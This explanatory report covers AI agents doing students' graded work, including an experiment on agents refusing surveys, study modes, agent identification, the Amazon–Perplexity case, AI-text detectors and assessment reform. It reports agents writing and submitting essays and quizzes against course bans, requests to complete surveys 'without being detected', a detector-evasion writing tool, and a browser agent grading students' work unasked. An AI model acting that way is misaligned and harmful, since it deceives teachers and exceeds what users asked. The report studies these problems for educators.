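Whether Claude should write a user's essay in chat is less clear. Anthropic's honesty standard covers what Claude sincerely asserts, which doesn't include a persuasive essay that a user requests. The decision instead depends on weighing benefits and harms, including how directly Claude would contribute and how much its help adds to what people can easily get elsewhere. Since other chatbots are easily available, Claude has a reason not to refuse to write the essay, but submitting it would give Claude a direct role,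 which is a reason not to do that.

The constitution also covers people who rely on Claude instead of learning. Anthropic is happy for Claude to write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how, but not if the person has said they want to improve. This distinction is based only on the user's own good. A student with no interest in statistics could sincerely endorse relying on Claude, and a future employer would still be misled about what the student knows.

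Anthropic also wants Claude to stay close to norms most people share, such as fairness and opposition to lying. Hardly anyone thinks it is fair to have someone else take a graded test for them, but people disagree about getting help with an outline. By these principles, Claude should decline to take a scored quiz for a student unless the course allows it, but it has much more freedom to help with drafts and feedback.

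### Asking a chatbot for a paper

In August 2026, the New York Times asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a student's paper, and all three agreed. They are the tools students use most, according to rawveg. Their makers did nothing to stop AI models from logging in to Canvas or Blackboard, according to IT之家, and had not acted on educators' requests that agents identify themselves there.

The Times's test shows that ChatGPT doesn't routinely refuse to write student papers, even though OpenAI bans academic dishonesty. The test is weaker evidence that OpenAI ignores its own rule, because the rule bans dishonest use, not essay writing. A chatbot that refused every request for a paper would also turn away students whose courses let them start from an AI draft.

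Completing coursework is harder to excuse when the agent also submits it, because the agent has access to the page that identifies it as coursework. In autumn 2025, educators posted videos of agents working in their courses. The Verge describes one in which ChatGPT's agent, with the assignment page open, wrote an essay and submitted it on Canvas.

Grammarly began as a spelling and grammar checker. The Times reported that it now also writes text from scratch, rewrites AI text to sound more human and replaces words that might set off AI detectors. A student might use the rewriting feature to improve stiff prose, but a feature for avoiding detectors has few honest uses in a course that bans AI. By offering one, Grammarly goes beyond failing to refuse improper requests and provides a tool that can help students hide their use of AI.

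### An experiment with online surveys

The best controlled evidence on when agents refuse concerns research surveys, not courses. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied whether people paid to answer such surveys were using AI to answer them. Few people had browser agents when Xu and Malkin collected their main data in summer 2025, so in February 2026 they tested three agents themselves, from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity.

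Xu and Malkin used three versions of the survey, which took about five minutes and covered people's views on drones and privacy. The baseline had no rule on AI. The second opened with a page where the researchers said they needed the "real opinions of real people" and asked participants to agree not to use AI. The third blocked copying and pasting.

They also used three kinds of request. One simply told the agent to fill out the survey, another added that the user was strongly for or against new technology, and the last told the agent to complete the survey "naturally without being detected". Each agent had ten runs for every combination of survey and request, 270 runs in all. Adding up the three requests gives these totals:

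| Survey version | Claude completed | Gemini completed | Perplexity completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Page asking for no AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Copying and pasting blocked | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros have different causes. Gemini refused every time because it inferred from the consent form that the researchers wanted answers from real people. Claude refused all 30 surveys that opened with the request not to use AI. Perplexity's zero in the last row was a technical failure rather than a refusal. Its agent entered text by pasting and got stuck when the page blocked pasting.

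The wording of the request also mattered. On the baseline survey, Claude completed 5 of 10 runs after the plain request, 9 after the request that included an opinion and 3 after the request to avoid detection. The rise from 5 to 9 may be chance, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if including the opinion had no effect. If the rise is real, the reason may be that an agent that knows the user's opinion is a little closer to recording the user's own answers. Perplexity's completions fell from 10 of 10 to 2 of 10 when it was told to avoid detection, which is very unlikely to be chance. Xu and Malkin think this request alerted the agents to the importance of authentic answers.

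A request not to use AI cut the combined completions of Claude and Perplexity from 38 of 60 to 7 of 60. All seven were by Perplexity, which chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would not use AI. Xu and Malkin had also tried the request on human participants. The share they suspected of using AI fell from 8% to zero, but with only 50 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

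When the survey asked about AI use, Claude and Perplexity disclosed it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed between them, though twice they named ChatGPT instead of themselves. In one optional comment box, Claude wrote that an AI agent had filled out the survey.

An agent that completes no surveys in 30 runs may still complete some in later runs. If it completed one in ten on average, it would have about a 4% chance of completing none in 30. Users can also try again. If an agent accepts a request half the time, as Claude did with the plain request, a user who asks three times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting the work done at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

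AI agents might complete exams more or less readily than surveys. When Claude refused the baseline survey, it explained that "surveys typically ask for personal opinions". That reason wouldn't apply to a question about standard deviation, which has a right answer that Claude can supply. Quizzes also seldom open with a consent form like the one that alerted Gemini. However, cheating on exams is much more familiar than faking surveys, so a model might more readily recognise it as wrong. The companies have also released new models since February, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

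The finding most likely to generalize is that agents can respond to a rule on the page. This weakens the companies' argument that a general tool can't know which help a teacher allows. A teacher can write "complete this quiz without AI" at the top of a quiz with no downside, and some agents may comply. But Xu and Malkin warn that users could give agents more detailed instructions than they did, so an unsupervised exam still needs more protection than a notice.

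### Tests on real quizzes

Teachers have often tested agents on quizzes, but they have mostly shown that an agent can complete one. Agents occasionally refuse, but few teachers have counted how often. A physics teacher whose slides appear in *Agentic AI* told his agent to take the exam "as 'test student'". An agent could reasonably take this to mean that no real grade was at stake. The trial is therefore good evidence that the agent can take an exam, but not of what it would do for a student who was cheating.

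Agents may also do more than their users ask. According to the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, Comet reportedly logged in to Canvas and started grading students' work and writing feedback without being asked.

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release a new model. These reports typically cover weapons, self-harm and attacks that use a web page to hijack an agent. No company seems to have published how often its models refuse to do graded coursework.

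A researcher could easily adapt Xu and Malkin's design by building a small course with scored and practice quizzes that bans AI on some pages, allows it on others and says nothing about it on the rest. Each agent would attempt every version 30 times from an ordinary student account. The practice quizzes and the pages that allow AI are as important as the bans because they would show how often an agent refuses to help honest users. Without those figures, a company could look responsible even if its agent refused everything that resembled schoolwork.

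AI companies can restrict particular kinds of action by their agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask for permission before purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Submitting a quiz for marks is similarly recognisable. A mistaken bank transfer can harm the user more than a mistaken quiz submission, which helps to explain why OpenAI restricted transfers first.

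### Study modes

AI companies have responded to worries about learning mainly by adding a separate mode for students. Anthropic announced a learning mode for universities in April 2025. OpenAI's study mode followed in July, and Google's Guided Learning in August. In each, the model asks questions and gives hints so that the student works towards the answer.

OpenAI built study mode by giving the model instructions written with teachers and other education experts. It chose instructions over retraining so that it could improve the mode quickly, and accepted that the model's behaviour would be less consistent. Students could switch the mode off at any time, and at launch OpenAI gave parents and universities no way to lock it on. A lock would have limited effect, because a student can use another account or chatbot.

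Study modes resemble GPT Tutor, a program that gave pupils hints in a school experiment in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues. An ordinary chatbot lowered pupils' exam scores in that experiment, but GPT Tutor did not. The researchers decided which pupils got the tutor, whereas students can turn study modes off. The students most likely to copy answers are also the most likely to turn them off, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller.

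A study mode in a chat window also doesn't stop an agent in a browser tab from doing coursework. Mills was using Comet's student mode when the browser began taking quizzes in her test account, so labeling a mode for students is not a safeguard by itself. Study modes are useful to people who want to learn, but they don't enforce the ban on academic dishonesty, and a company that cites its study mode when asked about cheating hasn't answered the question.

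### Selling to students

Students are valuable customers for AI companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that users under 26 sent nearly half the messages in its sample of adult users. About a tenth of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. Many of those requests were surely honest, but a company with so many young users has a commercial reason to avoid frustrating them.

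AI companies' free offers have often suited the academic calendar. In spring 2025, OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students its paid plan free until the end of May, which covered most final exams. Tiku reports in *These teachers fight AI cheating* that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving schoolteachers a year of free use and school districts free access, while Perplexity had a student discount. Around the same time, New York's mayor temporarily banned generative AI in schools below high school, and Los Angeles temporarily banned it on school-issued devices.

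A student discount doesn't encourage cheating any more than a laptop discount does. In an open letter to Perplexity, Marc Watkins objected instead to what the company showed students, including its use of "student-aged influencers to portray the most nihilistic depiction" of AI in higher education, in a passage quoted by Network for Public Education. The company's usage policy bans presenting AI content as human work, but far more students will have seen the advertisements than the policy. An advertisement in which a browser takes a quiz implies that the company doesn't expect anyone to follow the rule.

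Blackboard's *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* names Perplexity's Comet and Google's homework-help feature as products that companies were actively marketing to learners. In July 2026, The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* described large technology companies and small start-ups using social media to promote tools for fooling teachers and AI detectors. For a company whose policy bans deceit, such a campaign is worse than a product's occasional failure to refuse a request, because someone at the company approved the campaign.

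Universities are also customers of AI companies, which may make them slower to complain. The California State University system signed a deal with OpenAI worth millions of dollars. One person there told the Times they had received no guidance on discouraging students from using AI, only more opportunities to learn how to use it. The university may well have good educational reasons for the deal. It could also have used the negotiations to ask OpenAI to make its agent decline scored quizzes in students' course accounts, which an individual teacher has little power to demand.

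### Why the bans are weakly enforced

OpenAI introduces its usage policies by saying that it wants to maximise users' control and that it assumes the best of them. Those are good reasons to answer an ambiguous question, but they are less convincing once the software has opened a page labelled "Quiz 4, 20 points, no AI", because the user's intentions are then fairly clear.

Privacy is a more serious concern. To punish cheating after the fact, a company would have to search students' conversations, decide which ones broke a course's rules, and perhaps have staff read them. Many honest students would rightly object. If the agent declines the quiz instead, the company doesn't have to search conversations or keep a file on the student. Perplexity told the Times that making agents identify themselves on course platforms would put students' "privacy and security at risk", but this objection doesn't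 apply to an agent that doesn't answer graded questions.

Companies also have to set priorities. Anthropic uses real-time safeguards that can block outputs in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, where a single failure could do enormous harm. Coursework needs only simpler measures, such as an instruction to the browser agent and regular tests of whether it works, because occasional mistakes would be tolerable.

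Google's products suggest that a company can have its agent refuse to stand in for a person while its chatbot remains more permissive. The Gemini chatbot wrote the Times's student paper, while the Gemini browser agent refused all 90 surveys. The two tests are not directly comparable. The agent also refused when the user had stated an opinion for it to express, which is a drawback for people who have trouble using a keyboard and want to dictate their own answers. They need an agent that can distinguish entering a user's answers from making them up.

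The gap between the companies' bans on academic dishonesty and what their products do is partly defensible in ordinary chat, because a company often can't tell whether an essay is for a course or whether the teacher would mind. The companies' explanations are weak when an agent completes a scored quiz inside a student's account. The English law on contract cheating gives them another reason to act, because a company that has banned academic dishonesty in writing would find it even harder to claim it didn't know what its agent was doing in a quiz.

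## Making agents identify themselves, and detecting those that do not

AI companies' agents don't reliably decline to take scored quizzes, and a teacher knows better than any company what help a course allows. Some educators and course platforms therefore want agents to identify themselves whenever they act on a course platform, and want the platform or the teacher, rather than the user or the model, to decide what agents may do there.

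### The case for letting the course decide

Rules on AI differ between courses, and between tasks in the same course. A data analysis teacher who wants students to learn to direct agents might allow agents in the graded weekly lab but bar them from quizzes that check whether students can read a regression table themselves. An assistant that declined all graded work would refuse the lab, and one that did whatever the user asked would take the quizzes. If agents identified themselves, the course platform could allow them in the lab and block them from the quizzes.

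Identification would also help students who use agents for harmless tasks. A university could let any identified agent open lectures and collect deadlines, and its disability office could approve an agent that types the answers a student dictates.

The university also vouches for the credential, so it has a good claim to decide how students may earn it. It could set unreasonable rules, such as barring agents even from the reading list, but students would then know whom to complain to. If agents identified themselves, the university would also learn how many students use them, and for what. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) gives this as a main reason for identification, because universities could then base their policies on what students do.

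### How an agent could identify itself

Every browser sends websites a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that gives its name and version. The maker of an agentic browser could add the agent's name whenever the agent, rather than the person, is acting. This would take almost no work, but any program can send any text, so a site has to take the string on trust. Leaving a name out isn't suspicious in itself. Mike Masnick points out on Techdirt that browsers, privacy tools and testing software do it every day.

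Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. In February 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force published HTTP Message Signatures, a technical standard for signing web requests. An agent's maker creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. When the agent requests a page or submits an answer, the maker's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the site's name and an expiry time. The course platform checks the signature with the public key. The check succeeds only if someone holding the private key signed those exact details, so a program without that key can't impersonate the agent.

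A working group at the Task Force has been adapting the standard for bots and agents since 2025, under the name Web Bot Auth. That year, OpenAI told website owners that its ChatGPT agent, which ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers, signed its requests this way. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, began checking such signatures. The method therefore already worked in at least one popular product when Blackboard called in February 2026 for agent makers to adopt it. Blackboard promised that if they did, it would give administrators tools to track and report on agents.

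Signing is more awkward for browsers like Comet that run on the student's own computer, because a private key stored there could leak. But Comet's assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), so those servers could probably hold the key and sign for it. An agent that runs entirely on the student's computer has no server to do this.

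A third method is to put rules for agents in the page's code. A quiz page could carry a label such as "graded: yes; agents: read only". The nearest established standard is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants search engines' crawlers to avoid. It works only because the big search companies choose to respect it, and it was not designed for a program acting for a logged-in student. WebMCP, the browser standard that lets a site list the actions an agent may take, fits better. There doesn't yet seem to be a standard label for graded work.

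Teachers can already address agents in a written notice, since agents read ordinary sentences and some comply with them, as Xu and Malkin's survey experiment found. In *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, Watkins (2026) argues for writing transparent directions for chatbots as well as students. A notice also protects privacy, because the student reveals nothing to the university. However, the teacher can't tell whether the agent complied.

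Signing depends on the companies that make the agents. A valid signature shows that an agent was there, but a missing one doesn't distinguish an unsigned agent from a student clicking by hand. Silent Student, which sells finished homework, has no reason to sign. A mainstream company might also hesitate to go first if it expected students to switch to a rival's anonymous agent. A law or a joint agreement would remove that worry, at least among the large companies.

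### Perplexity's privacy objection

Perplexity has objected that identification on course platforms "would put the student's privacy and security at risk", in a statement quoted by rawveg.

Making agents identify themselves carries privacy and security risks. A student who uses an agent because of a disability may not want a teacher to know, and a teacher who distrusts AI might mark a student down for using an agent that only opened the reading. Records of agent use could also leak. In May 2026, hackers stole roughly 275 million records from Instructure, the maker of Canvas, affecting about 8,800 institutions, according to The Daily Nexus' *What Canvas knows about you* (2026). On the open web, a malicious page that detects an agent can show it instructions meant to hijack it.

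A university already knows who has logged in, which pages they open and what they submit. An agent's signature doesn't have to contain the student's name, so the only new information would be that software made the clicks. Perplexity learns much more, because when a user gives its Comet assistant a task, the assistant takes screenshots of what is in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. On a course platform, those screenshots could show marks, a teacher's comments, and posts by classmates who never agreed to share them with Perplexity.

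Universities could address the genuine risks by limiting what they record and share. A platform could check for agents only at graded steps and delete the results after the deadline for grade appeals. The disability office could approve an agent without telling the teacher why. With these limits, the objection is weak for scored quizzes but stronger for lectures and readings, where the university has much less need to know whether a student used an agent.

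### What course platforms say they can block

Blackboard says that no course platform or other web service can currently detect agents reliably, much less block them, because agents use the student's own account. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* also describes agents as undetectable in Brightspace and other platforms.

Instructure gave a similar answer in autumn 2025 to a user's request on its forum, *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, to block every agent that a college hadn't approved. Renee Carney of Instructure's community team replied that colleges can already stop students from creating API tokens, the access codes that some programs use to connect directly to Canvas. She offered no way to block agents working in a browser where the student has logged in. She recommended proctoring and lockdown browsers for important exams, and assignments on which AI is less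 of a shortcut.

According to the University of Missouri System (2025), the proctoring service Honorlock, which supervises the student's computer, halts a protected exam if the student opens Chrome's homework-help sidebar and lets the student continue only after they close the sidebar.

Educators want learning platforms to do more about agents. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) urged Instructure, which makes Canvas, to build tools for detecting and blocking agents, share its plans with colleges, and reach agreements with AI companies that would keep agents out of parts of Canvas. The chancellor's office of California's community colleges was also testing network restrictions with security companies.

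The Modern Language Association's October 2025 statement calls on lawmakers, platforms and browser makers to cooperate so that institutions have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed", as quoted in Academic Freedom on the Line's *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue*. An option is better than a universal block because a course could still admit agents, but somebody would have to control the setting. Matthew Kirschenbaum, who sits on the task force that drafted the statement, told the MLA Newsletter that teachers should have seats on the committees that choose software and sign the contracts.

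### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The main legal test of whether a website can refuse its users' agents is a case about shopping. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told it that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to identify Comet. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

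Amazon initially won. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She also found that Comet sent private user data to Perplexity's servers.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that this means a person. They regarded Comet's assistant as a tool, and found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime just to use an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates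 Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

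Under the ruling, hacking law gives universities little help against an AI browser running on a student's own computer, at least in the western states where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind lower courts. But the ruling is narrow, and the judges wrote that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A service that logs in to Canvas from its own servers with a student's password may be more exposed to liability. In an earlier case, the same court held a company liable for directly causing messages to go out on Facebook.

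Contract law is the more promising route. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn lost a hacking-law argument against the data company hiQ but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction, after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Universities are in a better position than Amazon because their students have usually accepted a code of conduct, and a university can discipline them without suing anyone.

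But contract terms bind users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, warns that if websites add more such terms, people could face serious legal trouble for ordinary browsing. A university could avoid most of that problem by banning agents only from graded work, since a ban across all of Canvas would put a blind student in breach for having an agent open the syllabus.

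Websites may also still use technical blocks. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and showed Muse's users a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so a site can evidently detect some agents that don't identify themselves. This is consistent with Blackboard's claim that nobody can do so reliably. Mistakes also matter less to a shop than to an exam platform. Amazon loses a sale if it turns away a real customer, but a student wrongly locked out in the middle of an exam may fail the course.

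### Activity logs and typing records

Course platforms log when a student opens a page, starts a quiz and submits it. These logs can justify some suspicion, for example when a student completes a 40-question quiz in two minutes without opening the reading. But unusual activity often has an innocent explanation. Logs also can't confirm that a person did the work, even when they look normal.

In 2021, Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of looking at course material on Canvas during remote exams. A Canvas page left open on a phone or second computer can create log entries without anyone looking at it, and the school eventually dropped all the charges. Instructure, which makes Canvas, says in its guide that quiz logs are for investigating problems with a quiz, not for identifying cheating. Nobody seems to have published error rates for recognising agents from such logs.

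Typing records show each insertion, deletion and paste in an essay. Google Docs keeps a version history, and Grammarly's Authorship feature labels text as typed, pasted or AI-generated. If an argument changes over several evenings, the student probably worked on it. However, words don't always enter a document the way the student came up with them, so a student who drafts on paper or dictates can look guilty. Many people would also dislike having a teacher watch every false start. Typing records are therefore more useful for answering an accusation than for making one. They don't help with multiple-choice quizzes.

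### How accurate AI-text detectors are

An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that AI produced a piece of writing. Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable the words were, since language models tend to choose likely ones. Newer detectors are models trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds flag a text when its score reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also flags more honest writers, so a single "accuracy" figure means little. A teacher needs to know both the share of AI texts the detector catches and the share of human texts it wrongly flags.

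Much of the bad reputation of AI-text detectors dates from 2023. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written. They rarely made this mistake on essays by American eighth-graders.

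The best detectors of AI writing have improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open-source one on writing of many kinds and lengths. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when other software had rewritten the AI text to sound human. It was the only detector that could keep the share of human texts wrongly flagged to 0.5% or less without missing many more AI texts.

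People who know AI writing well can match this. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, five people who often used AI for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. That gives some support to the teachers who say they can recognise AI work in seconds. But markers who aren't looking for AI do far worse. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to psychology exams at a British university, and markers missed 94% of them.

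These results come from models that companies have since replaced, and a detector can get worse when a new model writes differently. A university can easily check one part of a detector's accuracy, how often it wrongly flags human writing, by running it on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which are almost certainly human. If it flagged none of 1,000 such essays, the rate of wrongful flags on similar writing would very probably be below 0.3%.

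### Innocent students among those flagged

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and 100 of them cheat by having AI write it. A detector catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900 students. It therefore flags 80 cheats and 18 honest students, so about 18% of the 98 accused students are innocent. The chance that an accusation is wrong is about nine times the 2% chance that an honest student is flagged.

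The result depends heavily on how many students cheat and on the detector's error rate. The table keeps the number of students at 1,000 and the share of cheats caught at 80%:

| Students who cheat | Honest students wrongly flagged | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged, on average | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 16 | 19.6 | 55% |
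| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 16 | 4.9 | 23% |

A detector's flags are thus least reliable in classes where the fewest students cheat. Many universities find a student guilty of misconduct if cheating is more likely than not. In the first row, a flag alone would meet that standard because 82% of flags are correct. A university that relied on flags alone would therefore punish all 18 innocent students who were flagged.

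The risk of a false flag also grows over a degree. If an honest student writes ten essays, each with a 2% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles AI writing, while never flagging most classmates. A disciplinary panel might treat the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though the detector has only repeated its error.

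### Why universities are dropping detectors

Vanderbilt University was an early example of the trend away from detectors that AFP reported. In August 2023 it switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, and published its reasons. Turnitin said the detector had a false-positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt had run 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software the year before, so even at that rate, around 750 could have been wrongly flagged. The university also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector reached its scores, and worried about students' privacy and bias against non-native speakers.

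Australian Catholic University's experience suggests that heavy use of AI detectors can put many students through investigations that end with the case being dismissed. The university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to an October 2025 report by the broadcaster ABC. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and in March 2025 it stopped using Turnitin's detector. The share of dismissed cases isn't the detector's error rate, because some of the students the university cleared may have cheated and some of those it punished may not have.

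Pangram's results weaken the objection that detectors flag human writing as AI, so universities that gave up on detectors in 2023 have some reason to reconsider them. But better accuracy doesn't solve the other problems. A detector can't distinguish a student who had AI write the essay from one whose teacher allowed AI to polish the English. It can't detect AI use in a multiple-choice quiz, which is the graded work that agents do most easily. A detector's score also gives an accused student nothing to rebut, whereas in a plagiarism case the copied passage can be compared with its source.

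A flag is therefore a better reason to talk to the student than to penalize them. A student who wrote the essay can usually explain why the argument develops as it does, and ten minutes of questions will often show whether they wrote it. A teacher with 200 students in an online course can't do that for every essay.

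## How universities and test providers are changing assessment

Teachers can't question every student about every essay, so many assessment researchers think credentials should depend partly on work that students do under supervision at a few important points. Universities and test providers have started adopting this approach, some much faster than others.

### Why the issuer should change

Phillip Dawson, who doubts that universities can block services like Silent Student, is one of the main advocates of this view. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main problem with cheating is that it leaves a university unable to certify what its students can do. Researchers call this a problem of validity, which is roughly how well a mark supports the conclusions people draw from it. The usual objections are that cheating is unfair and that the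 cheat learns less, but students also learn less when they take a part-time job, and universities don't punish them for that.

If validity matters most, a university can have good reason to change an assessment without suspecting anyone of cheating. When an agent could have taken an online quiz, the scores are weak evidence of what any student in the class knows, even an honest one. Measures against cheating must also preserve validity, because even a secure exam gives a false picture of what a disabled student knows if that student can't take it properly.

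Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue in *Talk is cheap* that clearer rules won't solve the problem. Many universities use a "traffic light" system, where a red, amber or green label shows how much AI an assignment allows. Cameras and police enforce real traffic lights, but a student can ignore a red label at little risk. Corbin and colleagues call this an "enforcement illusion" and say universities should change the task itself. Notices can still have some effect, since some agents in Xu and Malkin's survey experiment stopped when the page included a request to stop. But a student whose agent ignores the notice gets the same record as a student who obeyed it.

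Supervision also works without help from any AI company. It stops an agent in a mainstream browser, a service like Silent Student and a paid human impersonator. Some teachers resent having to deal with a problem that AI companies created, and they have a point. Their complaint justifies demanding more of the companies, but a university that waits for them to act will keep issuing grades it can't vouch for.

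### Secured and open work at Sydney

*The Sydney Assessment Framework*, from the University of Sydney, divides all assessment into secured and open. Students do secured assessments, such as written exams, orals, laboratory tests and hospital placements, in person and under supervision, which can include checks for smart glasses, rings and earpieces. The examiner decides whether students may use AI in them. All other assessment is open, and teachers can't ban or restrict AI in it.

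Universities have a reason to drop a ban on AI that nobody can enforce, because it binds only honest students. Open work, in which students may use AI, is mainly for learning and feedback. A teacher can also combine it with supervised assessment, for instance by letting students prepare a presentation with AI and then questioning them about it in person.

Supervising every assessment would be a huge job. In 2024, University of Sydney students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions. They sat final exams about 220,000 times and supervised tests during the semester about 67,000 times. If the total includes these sittings, they made up only 13% of it, though supervised class tasks and placements would raise the supervised share. Given this scale, and because supervision is expensive, inconvenient and intrusive, the university wants to plan secured assessments at milestones across a whole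 degree. It scheduled the new categories first for courses starting in the second semester of 2025, then for those in the first semester of 2026.

Dividing assessment into secured and open parts protects a grade only if high marks on the open part can't make up for failing the secured part. At Sydney, a written final exam counts for between 30% and 60% of the mark. If the exam counts for 40%, open work counts for 60%, and the pass mark is 50, a student whose agent earns 90% on the open work has 54 marks and would pass even with a blank exam paper. To prevent this, a university has to make passing the secured part compulsory or check the same skills elsewhere in the degree.

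### What regulators and campaigners ask for

Australia's regulator, TEQSA, has pushed universities hardest. It obtained an action plan on AI from every Australian higher education provider in July 2024, and in September 2025 it published guidance titled *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*. In it, Lodge, Bearman, Dawson and colleagues (2025) call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". They say teachers can allow AI in a task, make it irrelevant to what the student has to show, or supervise the student. They also warn that a teacher who allows AI for part of a task has usually, in practice, allowed it for the whole task.

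A university can put at least one secured task in every course and fail anyone who doesn't pass it. This is quick to introduce and lets teachers design their own tasks, but its security depends on dozens of teachers each securing their tasks properly. Alternatively, a university can spread fewer secured assessments over the whole degree. That takes much more coordination, and it suits nursing better than an arts degree in which students choose most of their courses. Lodge and colleagues also describe mixtures of the two.

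Compulsory secured tasks also put honest students at risk of resits. If a well-prepared student has a 98% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, the chance of completing the degree without a resit is about 62% with one task in each of 24 courses (0.98²⁴) and 89% with six milestone tasks. But a single check for the whole degree is too few. If 20% of incompetent candidates pass an exam, then 20% of them graduate when it is the only check, compared with about one in 125 when they must pass three such exams on different material.

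The guidance isn't binding, but Australian law requires students to demonstrate the outcomes of their degree, and TEQSA decides whether providers meet that standard. At least one large university, the University of New South Wales, has set firm deadlines for putting the idea into practice. Its procedure, in force since June 2026, requires it to use secure assessments to check the outcomes of its degree programmes from January 2027, and to plan assessment across whole programmes from January 2028 (UNSW, 2026).

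British universities seem to be moving more slowly. In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange called on them to end unsupervised remote exams immediately. Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, based the report on freedom-of-information requests sent to 120 universities in 2024. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026), 78% used remote online exams for marks that counted, and only 10% supervised all of them online. About a third of the universities' policies on these exams didn't mention generative AI, and 70% of universities planned to keep using unsupervised ones. Some may have changed their plans since 2024.

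Unsupervised exams used to be better evidence of what students know than they are now. In spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, the pandemic moved courses at Iowa State University online. Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn compared the exam scores of about 2,000 students there before and after the move. Scores on the unsupervised online exams had a correlation of 0.59 with the same students' earlier classroom scores, so students who did well in the classroom tended to do well online. But in Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown in 2026, scores on the unsupervised midterm did little to predict who would do well under supervision.

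### The MIT committee's report

A committee of professors, students and staff at MIT (2026) studied AI in teaching for five months and reported in August. It concluded that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and programming. This is the judgement of people who set such assignments, and a credible answer may still be wrong, but the conclusion is notable given the standard of MIT's problem sets.

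The committee was more worried about learning than about cheating. Fewer students were coming to office hours or taking part in online discussions, and instructors had noticed fewer study groups. The problem set, which MIT students have traditionally struggled through together, was losing its value for both teaching and assessment.

Many instructors had responded by giving exams more weight, which the committee thought could backfire. Students have less reason to spend twenty hours on a hard problem if only a timed test counts, and a timed test can't show whether they can do that kind of work. The committee recommends oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and homework followed by a conversation in class. It also wants supervised rooms where students can work on long assignments, using computers with limited AI or none. These changes would require more teaching assistants and perhaps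 smaller classes.

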